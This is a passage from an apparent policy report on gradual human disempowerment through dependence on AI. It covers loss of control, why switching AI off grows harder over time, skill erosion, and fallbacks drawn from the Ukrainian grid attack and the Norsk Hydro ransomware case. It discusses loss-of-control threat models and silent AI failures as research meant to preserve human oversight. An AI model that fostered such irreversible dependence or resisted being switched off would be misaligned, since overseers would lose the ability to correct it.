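6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and they can't reverse the change.

According to this argument, states that once relied on people come to rely on AI instead, and eventually nobody can go back. Companies and officials can bring about the whole change by responding sensibly to the incentives they face, so no AI has to seek power at any stage.

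The closest real example is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe how such a state can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, while citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts similar effects in a state that lives on taxes from AI. But Norway also earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions predated the oil income. Today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before they came to rely on AI.

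AI could weaken those institutions in ways that oil can't, because it could also draft laws and break up protests. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders. If machines did the policing, a government could ignore a protest that would once have brought it down.

Sharing the profits from AI would not fully solve the problem. If most people lived on government payments, they would be better off than with no income, but the government would have more power over them than when they support themselves.

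The argument is strongest if AI can eventually do almost everything people do for a state, and Kulveit and colleagues give no measurements of how far that has gone. The narrower claim that a government can lose the ability to take back a single task rests on much weaker assumptions. It can be true even if the government still wants to serve its people and they can still vote it out.

### The right to switch off and the ability to

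An organisation may keep full legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find the system hard to switch off because there is no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore ask whether people can reverse a delegation in practice. They don't treat dependence alone as disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the system and their institutions may still be able to revise the arrangement.

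*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a pensions ministry has lost control of pensions if it could not pay them without its AI, even if it can shut the AI down at any time. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, and the AI need not be especially advanced.

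By this definition, the ministry must be able to switch the AI off, notice when payments are going wrong and decide what to do instead, and it must have enough staff to carry out that decision. It must also be able to change its goals, for example by rewriting the pension rules when parliament changes the law. If only the AI's supplier can turn a new rule into working software, the ministry cannot change pensions without the supplier's help.

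*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the idea to a whole government. It describes a hypothetical future in which institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and steadily remove it. People can still vote and officials keep their titles, but automated processes determine what happens.

Official records give little idea of how close any government is to losing the ability to govern or to take tasks back from AI. US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by spring 2026, of which 445 were "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). An agency could stop some of these with no noticeable effect. To identify the ones it couldn't, an auditor would have to ask who did each job before AI and whether those people still work there.

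### Why leaving gets harder every year

Dependence on AI can reinforce itself. Once an AI does a task, the staff who used to do it leave or lose practice. Giving up the AI then becomes harder, so managers put it off, and meanwhile more staff leave.

Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers who assess claims by hand. It brings in an AI to do the work and stops replacing the 10% of caseworkers who leave each year. If it later switches the AI off, each experienced caseworker can train one newcomer a year while still doing a full job. After a year's training, newcomers start work and can train others. The table shows what switching the AI off would involve. Its last column assumes that a serious hidden fault in the AI would do as much harm as losing four years of the office's work.

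| Years since the AI arrived | Caseworkers left | Years to rebuild the staff | Work left undone meanwhile, in years of normal output | How likely a fault must be to justify switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 1 | 0.41 | 10% |
| 10 | 35 | 2 | 0.95 | 24% |
| 15 | 21 | 3 | 1.56 | 39% |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 2.18 | 54% |

Waiting until year 10 instead of year 5 to switch the AI off more than doubles the work left undone. A minister may still prefer to wait, because whoever switches it off takes the blame for the backlog, while a later minister gets the benefit.

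The last column shows why this is a safety problem as well as a management problem. After five years, officials can justify switching the AI off if they think there is at least a 10% chance of a serious fault. After 20 years, they would have to think a fault more likely than not. A silent failure may do much of its harm before it produces evidence that strong. A society that can't run without AI will therefore hesitate to stop AI it has come to distrust, even if everyone involved is careful and honest.

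These figures are illustrative, and an office that planned ahead could do much better. It could keep the AI running while new staff trained, as the Pentagon kept Claude running while engineers installed other models. That works well if the office is leaving because of price or politics, but if officials think the AI is wrongly refusing benefits, they would have to leave it running for up to four more years.

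The loop can start before an office adopts AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon take over. If students avoid training as caseworkers because they expect the job to disappear, the office will struggle to recruit them and will have more reason to buy AI, even if it never planned to cut staff.

Removing the AI does not reverse the loop. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the damage that remains after an organisation removes an AI system: too few skilled staff, the loss of unwritten knowledge, and less confidence in human decisions. For example, an office might have a complete manual for assessing claims but no one who knows which doctors' letters need closer checking.

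### Enfeeblement

The same worry about society as a whole is older than today's AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier warning that people would drift into such dependence on machines that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. According to the warning, this would happen without people handing over power on purpose or machines seizing it.

Researchers call this enfeeblement. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe it as a gradual loss of human ability through many small, individually reasonable decisions to let AI do something. They expect people to lose skills, confidence and the ability to recognise when an AI's advice is inappropriate. Organisations add to the problem when they automate lending or medical diagnosis, because people then lose the professionals who used to exercise judgement on their behalf.

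Enfeeblement is a loss of people's ability to do things, while disempowerment is a loss of their influence, and a country could suffer either without the other. A highly skilled population might have no say in how an automated state treats it. Alternatively, a well-meaning government might look after people who could no longer run anything themselves, and their lives might be pleasant until the AI failed.

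Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn the loop into a mathematical model. H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work they hand to AI. Skill changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part of the equation is learning, at a speed set by α, and the second is forgetting, at a speed set by β. People learn only from the share of work they still do, 1 − D, and learn faster if they already know something. In another equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. Together, the equations can settle with people either keeping all their skill and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and keeping no skill.

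In simulations, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI was less than 80% as capable as a human expert. When the AI reached 90%, skill fell to 0.16. If this is right, a country could use steadily improving AI for years with little loss of skill and then lose most of it after one more improvement.

The evidence for the model is thin. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate for medicine using the Polish colonoscopy study, but the similar Norwegian study found a much smaller change. They also fitted the model to school maths results from 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation, although much else changed in schools between 2003 and 2022. By their measure, GPT-4 passed the danger point of about 85% in March 2023. No general collapse of skill has followed, though one might take many years to appear.

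Park and colleagues also conclude that people who had lost nearly all their skill could not regain it in any useful time, even if the AI disappeared. Their equation suggests otherwise. With D set to zero, the time needed to get from skill H₀ to skill H₁ is proportional to

ln[(H₁ + 0.01)(1 − H₀) ÷ ((1 − H₁)(H₀ + 0.01))]

In the model, people who start with no skill need 6.8 units of practice time to reach 90% of full skill, while people who start with half need 2.2. If the second group needed two years, the first would need about six. That is far too long for a hospital or a power grid to wait, but the loss of skill would not be permanent. People in the model stay helpless mainly because they keep delegating while the AI is available, and a government could change that with a rule about who does the work.

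### Agencies that gave work to contractors

Outsourcing provides some evidence on whether a public agency can take work back. In 2002 the US Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to manage Deepwater, a programme to replace or modernise its ships and aircraft. The agency had recognised that it lacked the experience and staff to manage such a large purchase itself, according to *Coast Guard*, testimony from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

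The contract could have lasted up to 25 years, and officials widely saw it as a model for other agencies, according to Government Executive's *Out of Its Depth* (2007). Other agencies were short of expertise too. The Defense Department had cut its purchasing workforce by more than half between 1994 and 2005. With fewer experienced people to handle complicated contracts, agencies hired companies to manage their other contractors.

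Several of the projects went wrong, and in April 2007 the Coast Guard decided to manage the programme itself, as GAO recounts. The programme was by then worth $24.2 billion. The head of the service admitted that it had relied too heavily on contractors to do the work of government. A year later the Coast Guard's oversight had improved, but it was still struggling to hire enough experts, according to Washington Technology's *GAO* (2008). In 2009 it still relied on contractors for important jobs such as estimating costs.

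The Coast Guard kept its legal authority throughout and used it, but two years later it still did not have all the people it needed. The case supports the narrow claim about reversibility, but because the Coast Guard lacked the expertise from the start, the case is better evidence of how slowly an agency builds skills than of how it loses them.

American public transport agencies once had the expertise. From the 1970s to the 1990s, agencies in cities such as Washington and Atlanta employed hundreds of engineers and project managers to build their railways, according to IFP's policy proposal *Put transit staff in charge of their own projects*. The cost of their tunnelled lines was much closer to what other countries paid. Agencies have since handed more of the management to consultants, and IFP argues that each project leaves them more dependent on consultants than the last. This is the same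 loop of rising exit costs, but with consultants instead of AI.

Liscow, Nober and Slattery surveyed transport departments and contractors in all 50 US states for *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2024), and compared their answers with the costs of individual road projects. Respondents widely agreed that the departments had become understaffed. Brookings' *Why does building and maintaining highways in the US cost so much?* reports that costs were 16% lower when a department had one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between states) more staff relative to its state's population. A one standard deviation increase in the use of consultants was associated with 20% higher costs, or about $70,000 per lane-mile.

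These are correlations, and a state with difficult roads may both hire more consultants and pay more per mile. But *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* also found that costs varied a good deal depending on which government engineer was in charge, which suggests that expertise inside an agency matters even when contractors do the building.

There is little comparable evidence about AI. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers who rely on a capable AI assistant could gradually lose their knowledge and skills. It bases this warning on an analogy with research on other kinds of work and does not measure caseworkers' skills.

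Taking tasks back from AI may be harder than taking them back from contractors. When the Coast Guard wanted experts, it could try to hire them from its contractors. If the contractors had given the same work to AI, there would have been few experts anywhere to hire. Governments that want to be able to take tasks back therefore have an interest in preserving skills in private companies as well as in their own agencies.

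### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely because people would react. Jedlička examines Kulveit and colleagues' argument and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both include many feedback loops that worsen the danger and none that limit it. In Jedlička's view, they treat technology as driving history and society as merely watching.

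Jedlička instead proposes a set of social mechanisms that could each change the course of events. One is interpretation, which means that what people believe about AI will shape what happens, whether or not they are right. For example, if enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, whatever the state of its accounts. Similarly, if workers blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management, they may still organise against it.

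People also act together on their beliefs. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. But people whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a powerful group that defends it.

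Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's tight control to produce different results from the American approach, so disempowerment is unlikely to spread evenly across the world. In their private lives, some people may grow attached to AI, while others may resist it because they feel it limits their freedom.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful. The change could come before any such AI exists, and might slow or prevent its development. Warnings about disempowerment could then help prevent it.

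The critique identifies a real gap, though it overstates how passive people are in the original argument. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but argue that economic pressure would also influence governments and public opinion, and that automated security forces could make protest less effective. They also propose limits on AI and stronger democratic institutions, which assumes that some resistance is possible.

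Jedlička concedes that past societies often corrected their course in time, but warns against assuming that the next one will, since we are descended from those that did. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it. The paper also discusses lock-in, in which early choices become hard to reverse, as when Britain settled on one railway gauge in 1846. This supports the argument about rising exit costs.

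The timing of resistance matters most for a state that wants to take tasks back. Protests can force a government to switch off an AI, but the government would still need caseworkers who know how to assess claims. If the benefits office in the earlier example met strong opposition in year 5, it could rebuild its staff in a year. If the same opposition came in year 20, the office would have to choose between keeping an AI that people reject and going through four years of disruption.

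Early resistance is also the hardest to justify. Grey and Segerie describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can still change a technology's course while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. A government can partly escape this dilemma by keeping its own staff, because it can do so without first proving that the AI is harmful.

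### Electricity, writing and satellite navigation

Societies have gained a great deal from many technologies they now depend on. Few people in a rich country could live comfortably for a month without electricity. Writing probably weakened people's memories, as Plato's Socrates feared, but a literate society can store far more knowledge than anyone could memorise. Drivers who use satellite navigation learn less about their cities but get lost less often. Insisting on keeping every old skill would have meant giving up large benefits to avoid losses that hardly anyone now regrets.

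*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) accepts much of this. It aims for "governable dependence", in which people can observe what they rely on and keep the abilities their role still requires. A tax inspector might never need to add up figures by hand again, but would still need to recognise an assessment that makes no sense.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI differs from earlier tools because it may also take over the thinking around a task. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides which sum to do and what the answer means. Engineers can restart the grid after a blackout because they still know how it works. If AI had taken over both running a service and planning its repairs, a country could lose the service and the ability to work out how to restore it at once.

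*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) supports the first half of this reply by arguing that people now rely on generative AI to judge results and frame problems, as well as to carry out tasks. But it adds that people who do less of the work may become better at supervising it. For example, a doctor who no longer types notes could spend the time learning from difficult cases. Whether people's judgement gets worse or better may depend on how they use the time they save.

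Not everyone needs to keep that judgement. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares AI with elected representatives. Citizens can safely leave lawmaking to others as long as courts, journalists, opposition parties and ordinary argument give them ways to criticise and replace their representatives. For AI, some people would need to be able to build the systems, others to interpret them, those affected to challenge them, and institutions to change them. A country of 50 million might need only a few thousand people who could plan the recovery of its power, food and health services, but it would need to know who they were.

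The evidence that AI erodes this kind of judgement is still weak. The airline pilots flew well by hand but lost track of their route, which suggests that planning may fade sooner than manual skill, but they had relied on ordinary automation rather than AI. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is, for now, evidence against such erosion, because officials could still test the alternatives and organise the change.

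A direct test would be to give teams of officials a realistic failure, such as the loss of the system that pays benefits, and have them write a recovery plan without AI. Independent experts could score the plans without knowing who wrote them. If teams from departments that use AI heavily did worse, and the gap widened over several years, that would support the reply to the historical objection. The evidence would be stronger if the government had chosen at random which departments got AI first, because otherwise weaker departments might be the keenest to adopt it.

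A second test would give officials an AI-written recovery plan with several serious mistakes added, such as restarting a hospital's computers before its power supply is stable. If experienced staff caught the mistakes and newer staff didn't, the country would be losing its ability to plan a recovery as the experienced staff retired. If both groups caught them, AI would look more like electricity, which a society can depend on heavily because it still has people who know what to do when it fails.

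AI could also help with the recovery. A government that lost one supplier's model could use another to find the old procedures, train new staff and draft a plan. This would make many failures easier to survive than the loss of electricity, which has no ready substitute. A second model would help much less if the government had stopped trusting AI in general, because the government would then need people who could tell whether the model's plan was good.

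## Which fallbacks have worked, and what do they cost?

Fallbacks have worked best where people kept the old equipment in place and still knew how to use it. Ukrainian electricity companies restored power by hand within six hours of a cyberattack in 2015. By contrast, an Estonian airport lost its flights to Helsinki for a month in 2024 because satellite signals had become unreliable and it had no other approved way to guide airliners in.

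Neither case involved AI. Organisations have mostly had to use fallbacks for ordinary automation, computer networks or satellite navigation. The Pentagon's switch from Claude to other models is still the closest thing to a large test of a fallback for AI.

### Five kinds of fallback

An organisation that loses its AI can switch to another AI system, older software or manual work. It can also draw on stocks of goods, spare parts or printed information, or offer a reduced service that it planned in advance. Most organisations would combine several of these. A supermarket chain might reorder by a fixed rule, have staff correct the worst mistakes, and sell fewer products until its forecasts were available again.

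| Fallback | In an outage | After a withdrawal | In a silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI system | Works if staff have installed and tested it and it runs on separate computers | Works if the same company or government can't withdraw it too | Can reveal the fault if the two systems disagree |
| Older software | Works if it is still connected | Works for as long as someone maintains it | Can raise an alarm when the AI goes outside fixed limits |
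| Manual work | Works up to the number of trained staff | Works, but overtime can't last for months | Helps only if staff regularly check the AI's output |
| Stocks | Last until they run out | Buy time to find a substitute | May run down before anyone notices |
| Planned reduced service | Protects the most urgent work | Works for as long as the public will accept it | Starts only after someone finds the fault |

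Because silent failures come with no warning, an organisation also needs a regular way of checking its AI, whichever fallbacks it keeps.

### Power restored by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), which draws on a US government team's interviews with company staff, describes how the attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased software on control computers, disabled devices that carried commands to substations, and scheduled the computers' backup power supplies to switch off. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), they also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that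 customers could not report outages.

The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training institute. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:30 in the afternoon and had reconnected everyone by 6:56.

*Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) reported that the crews could do this because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. The companies had probably never thought of these controls as a defence against hackers. ICS-CERT's account does not record how often crews had practised, though they presumably used the controls during repairs.

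The companies took much longer to recover than their customers did. Two months later, all three were still running their networks under constraints. SANS also warned that operating without a control centre is risky, and that companies with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

Restoration time also depends on the number of crews. If a crew needs an hour for each substation, including travel, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours. With 300 substations, they would need 30 hours.

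Losing the control system did not cause the blackout. SANS has seen many such systems fail temporarily without causing an outage, because electricity keeps flowing until something opens a breaker. A grid that lost an AI used for planning might have some time to send people out before customers noticed.

### An aluminium company on paper

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, shut down its network and servers after a ransomware attack on 19 March 2019. Its machines had no direct connection to the shared IT platform, so most factories could keep working at first. But according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, they had lost their customer lists and order books and could not go on for long without them.

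According to Hydro, the smelters and several other divisions kept production close to normal through labour-intensive manual procedures. The worst-hit division, Extruded Solutions, shapes aluminium into parts for customers such as carmakers and builders, so it needs to know exactly what each customer ordered. Two days after the attack, it was at half capacity (Reuters, *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack*, 2019). After a week, its three main units had reached 70% to 80%, but a fourth, which makes building systems, was almost at a standstill. The main units reached about 90% by 5 April.

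The main units had lost between four and five days of normal production by 5 April, based on a rough estimate using these figures and the resilience curve. The estimate assumes that output stayed at 50% for the first two days and then rose evenly between reports.

One Belgian plant was hardly affected by the ransomware attack because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, printed out all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder. This cost almost nothing. Staff at other plants searched wastepaper baskets for old printouts. At one plant, workers set up old computers from storage to print order forms, and sales staff carried the forms to the factory floor, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*.

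Manual operation failed in some places because Hydro had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) describes how retired employees came back to help, including some who knew the old paper system. Hydro's communications chief, Halvor Molland, would not go as far as headlines saying pensioners had saved the company, but he concluded that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and should restore some manual controls.

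Retired staff could help in 2019 because they had worked there before the machines became automatic. If a similar attack happened 20 years later, few of them would be able to return.

Hydro had plans for a cyberattack and had rehearsed one, but it had not imagined losing so much at once. Managers had to write the warning notice at the head office entrance by hand because nobody could use a printer. Most of the group worked without its normal computers for six to eight weeks. Hydro put the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, which Briggs puts at roughly $71 million. This was the cost even with these fallbacks in use, and it would probably have been much higher if the smelters had also stopped.

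### Finding the way without satellites

The US Navy began replacing sextants and paper charts with computers in 2000. The Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and started again in 2015, according to Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015). Rear Admiral Michael White, the head of Navy training, said in NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) that the Navy had dropped the subject because training time was short and young officers had to learn a complex electronic system. By 2015 that system had become easier to use. The armed forces were also increasingly worried that an enemy could jam or hack the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite network.

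The new course includes only three hours on navigating by the stars, though nearly 600 midshipmen a year also get some practical experience on summer cruises. Three hours can't make a student a skilled navigator, but they do keep instructors and teaching materials in use. If the Navy lost GPS for a long time, its officers could build on what they had learned. The course therefore does more to shorten substitution time than to provide an immediate fallback.

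Tartu Airport in Estonia had no usable fallback. Its landing procedures relied on GPS, and interference forced two Finnair flights to turn back to Helsinki on 25 and 26 April 2024, according to Newsday. Finnair suspended the route from 29 April to 31 May (Visit Tartu, *Finnair resumes flights to Tartu*, 2024). Flights resumed on 2 June, the day after the airport gained a landing procedure that used ground-based radio equipment.

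Estonia already had such equipment. Aircraft above three kilometres had been able to use it as an alternative since March, according to Estonian Air Navigation Services' *It is now possible to land at Tartu Airport using DME procedures* (2024). But nobody had extended its use to landings at Tartu. A hospital could make the same mistake by buying a second AI system but never approving it for use with patients.

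The United States has planned a reduced service for aircraft that lose GPS. It is turning its older network of radio beacons into a backup that lets a pilot fly from beacon to beacon and land at an airport no more than 100 nautical miles away, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A light aircraft flying at 120 knots would take up to 50 minutes to cover that distance. Passengers might land away from their destination, but they would land safely, and the country doesn't have to maintain every beacon it once used. By July 2025 the FAA had published 430 of the 502 new beacon coverage areas it needs, according to its *Backup Navigation During a GPS disruption* (2025).

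The US government declared another backup, the ground-based navigation system Loran-C, obsolete in 2009 and began shutting it down in February 2010, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. Most estimates had put its running cost below $40 million a year. In 2018 a new law required the government to set up another ground-based system within two years, as a backup for GPS time signals, according to GPS World's *President signs National GPS Timing Resilience and Security Act* (2018).

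Britain is now paying to build a modern version, called eLoran. In November 2025 it announced £155 million for more resilient navigation and timing, including £71 million to begin that work. The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* cites research that a day without satellite navigation could cost the economy £1.4 billion. A £155 million backup that prevented that entire loss would pay for itself if the chance of one such day during its lifetime were above about 11%. The real threshold is higher, because the £71 million only starts eLoran and no backup would prevent the whole loss.

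A government can spend less on a fallback by covering only the most important part of a service. Mobile networks and financial markets need satellites mainly for accurate time, so a backup that supplies only the time would protect a lot of infrastructure. The same approach may work for AI. A hospital might need a fallback for finding urgent scans but not for drafting letters.

### How much practice is enough?

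Aviation regulators have thought for longer than most about how much manual practice people need, but they still haven't settled on an amount. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand regularly, including whole departures and arrivals and sometimes entire flights. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the figure. The captain should decide each time, based on the weather, traffic, tiredness and the crew's experience.

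The FAA warns that familiar exercises may not reveal how skilled a pilot is. It suggests surprising pilots with tasks such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the usual displays, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. It also wants pilots to practise the mental side of flying, such as working out where they are without a moving map. The Boeing 747 pilots struggled with this mental side.

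The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious about pilots practising manual flying on commercial flights. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) agrees that constant use of automation may weaken manual skills, but calls for a careful assessment of when they should do so. The agency found that some European airlines required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. It recommends that airlines use flight data to check whether practice makes flying less precise, and change their policies if it does.

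Both documents are advisory, so airlines can ignore them. Their approach would still suit other professions, because an employer could start with a modest amount of practice, measure the results and adjust.

### Downtime procedures in hospitals

Many hospitals keep written downtime procedures for when their electronic records fail. Staff switch to paper forms, look up patients in a recent printout or a read-only copy of the records, and carry test results by hand. When the system returns, they have to type in everything they recorded on paper. If a hospital treated 500 patients during the failure and each record took six minutes to enter, that would add 50 hours of work.

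Such procedures deal with missing information better than with missing labour. A nurse can use them to find a patient's allergies, but they don't provide the radiologists needed to read hundreds of extra mammograms. They also work best when failures are short. In London in 2024, relying on type O blood soon led to an appeal for more donors.

A downtime procedure for AI would need to list each department's AI tools and what staff should do without them. It should also name the person who can order a tool switched off, because otherwise staff may not feel entitled to act. For scans, it could specify the order in which staff read them, whom to call in, and when to start cancelling routine appointments.

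### The cost of keeping people in practice

Suppose an AI now does work that a public service used to do by hand. The service still employs 200 people who know the old method, but they have moved to other jobs. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

- Each person costs €60,000 a year for 200 working days, or €300 a day.
- Each spends 12 days a year practising without AI, which costs €720,000 in total. Trainers and equipment bring the cost to €1 million.
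- Every day without the service costs the public €1 million.
- If the AI fails, people in practice can restore 40% of the service from the second day, which saves €400,000 a day.
- People out of practice would need 30 days to relearn the work, and could then do just as much.

In a 10-day outage, practice saves nine days at €400,000 each, or €3.6 million. If such an outage has a 10% chance of happening each year, the expected saving is €360,000 a year, well below the €1 million cost. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

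| Length of outage | Expected yearly saving at a 2% chance | At a 10% chance | At a 30% chance | Chance needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | €0 | €0 | €0 | Never covers it |
| 3 days | €16,000 | €80,000 | €240,000 | More than one outage a year |
| 10 days | €72,000 | €360,000 | €1.08 million | 28% |
| 30 days | €232,000 | €1.16 million | €3.48 million | 9% |
| 90 days | €232,000 | €1.16 million | €3.48 million | 9% |

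Practice doesn't help in a very short outage, because the AI returns before people can take over. It helps much more as the outage gets longer, up to 30 days, by which time people without practice would have relearned the work anyway. If relearning took a year instead, practice would help far more in a 90-day outage. Regular practice is therefore most worthwhile for skills that take a long time to relearn, in services that could lose their AI for weeks.

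The result also depends heavily on whether the 200 people have other useful work. If the service employed them only as a reserve, their salaries would cost €12 million a year, and they would save only €11.6 million a year even if there were a 30-day outage every year. Swedish and Danish hospitals kept their radiologists busy with other patients after introducing AI, which is a much cheaper way to maintain a fallback.

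Practice days could also help staff detect silent failures, which the table leaves out. If each person handled 20 cases on a practice day, the service could compare about 4,000 human decisions a month with the AI's on the same cases. If the two normally disagreed on 5% of cases, there would be 200 disagreements a month. If the AI got worse and the rate rose to 7%, there would be 280, an increase far too large to be likely by chance. Staff would then need to find out whether the humans or the AI had been wrong.

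All the amounts are illustrative, and some losses are hard to measure in euros. If an outage could kill people, a government might pay for practice even when the chance of failure is lower, just as it pays for fire engines that are idle most of the day.

### Could practice harm the people served?

If AI does a job better than people, some people get worse service when staff practise without it. At the detection rates in the MASAI trial, a breast-screening service that saw 100,000 women a year and read 5% of their mammograms without AI could expect to miss about seven cancers each year that it would have found with AI.

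Radiologists can avoid most of this harm by practising on old mammograms with known outcomes. They can also read a new mammogram without AI, record their decision and then see the AI's findings. The woman still benefits from the AI, and the radiologist gets real practice. This takes longer than reading with AI from the start, but the extra time does less harm than a missed diagnosis.

A colonoscopy is harder to arrange this way, because the doctor has to find growths while the camera is inside the patient. The software could perhaps run unseen and alert the doctor only if the camera was about to move past a growth the doctor had missed. Where that isn't possible, staff can practise without AI on low-risk cases. A grid operator might plan an ordinary spring night without AI but use it during a heatwave. Airlines similarly reserve some manoeuvres for the simulator and let pilots fly others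 by hand in good weather.

Regular simulator training on false instrument readings did not seem to help the Boeing 747 pilots, perhaps because they had learned the exercise rather than the skill. Simulators may also leave out the practical problems that slow a real recovery, such as a missing password or a broken printer. An organisation that practises only in simulators should therefore occasionally test its staff on real work.

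### Too much work to do by hand

A hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day with AI might manage only 400 without it, even with staff in full practice. More practice would help a little, but it wouldn't make people two and a half times as fast.

The hospital can still protect most patients if it has decided in advance which scans to read first. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily scans are emergencies, 250 are urgent and 650 are routine. Staff who can read 400 scans a day could cover every emergency and urgent scan, plus 50 routine ones. If they read scans in order of arrival instead, they would reach only about 40 of the 100 emergencies that day.

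This works only if staff can tell which scans are urgent. In many hospitals, AI may do that sorting, so losing it would reduce capacity and also make it harder to decide which scans should come first. The doctor who orders a scan could mark its urgency on the request. This would be cruder than AI sorting, since some serious problems turn up in patients whose doctors did not suspect them, but it would still work without AI.

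To set priorities in advance, managers also have to admit how much they would leave undone. In this example, 600 routine scans would wait each day, and the backlog would reach 6,000 after ten days. If the hospital could read 1,200 scans a day once the AI returned, it would need another 30 days to clear the backlog while keeping up with new scans. If the AI were withdrawn permanently, the hospital would have to hire more people or stop offering some scans. It should make that choice before it expands its services to use the capacity AI provides.

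### Withdrawal drills

In a withdrawal drill, an organisation switches off its AI on a planned date and tries to keep operating without it. This measures fallback capacity directly, which staffing lists and written plans cannot do.

A related exercise is the "Day Without Internet", in which staff run essential equipment by hand. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, suggests it for small operators of services such as water and health care that can't afford strong computer security. The suggestion is part of its *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a project due to finish on 10 December 2026 that focuses mainly on cyberattacks that use AI. A similar drill could test dependence on AI.

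Before the drill, managers would agree on the lowest acceptable level of service and when to stop. During it, they would record how long staff took to begin manual work, how much they completed each hour, and how many mistakes they made. The AI could keep running with its output visible only to a supervisor, who could step in if staff missed something dangerous. Comparing the staff's decisions with the AI's afterwards would show where people had lost skill and where the AI had been wrong.

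Short drills are likely to make a fallback look better than it is, because staff can work overtime for a few days. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example switches off its AI for two days, and staff read 250 scans on the first day and 400 on the second. If managers had set a minimum of 350 a day, the hospital would seem to have recovered by the second day. But if staff worked 12 hours to read 400 scans, they would read only about 267 in a normal eight-hour day at the same rate, so the hospital would fall below its minimum once they could no longer work overtime. Managers should therefore record hours worked as well as output.

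A drill at one hospital can also mislead a government, because that hospital may borrow staff or send patients elsewhere. To learn how the country would cope if every hospital lost the same AI, the government would need to switch that AI off across a whole region, or at least forbid the hospital to ask for outside help. It should start small, because large drills are expensive. In the cost example, manual work restored only 40% of the service, so a drill across the whole service would cost the public at least €600,000 a day. If the service had 20 equal sites, testing one would cost about €30,000 a day.

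The first drill should be announced in advance, because it is partly meant to find missing forms and forgotten passwords. Later drills could come with less warning and remove more of what staff rely on. Hydro's rehearsals had not prepared it for losing nearly everything at once, and the Ukrainian companies lost telephone lines and backup power along with their control systems. A useful drill might therefore involve removing the AI, the network and the most experienced employee on the same day.

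To test whether staff would notice a silent failure, which switching the AI off can't show, a supervisor could add known mistakes to the AI's output and measure how long staff take to report them. Someone would need to be ready to stop any mistake before it does harm. After the attack in Ukraine, ICS-CERT similarly told operators to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation. If staff took three weeks to notice that an AI was ordering too little food, a supermarket would know that it needed better checks more urgently than another supplier.

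## What do laws require, and what has been proposed?

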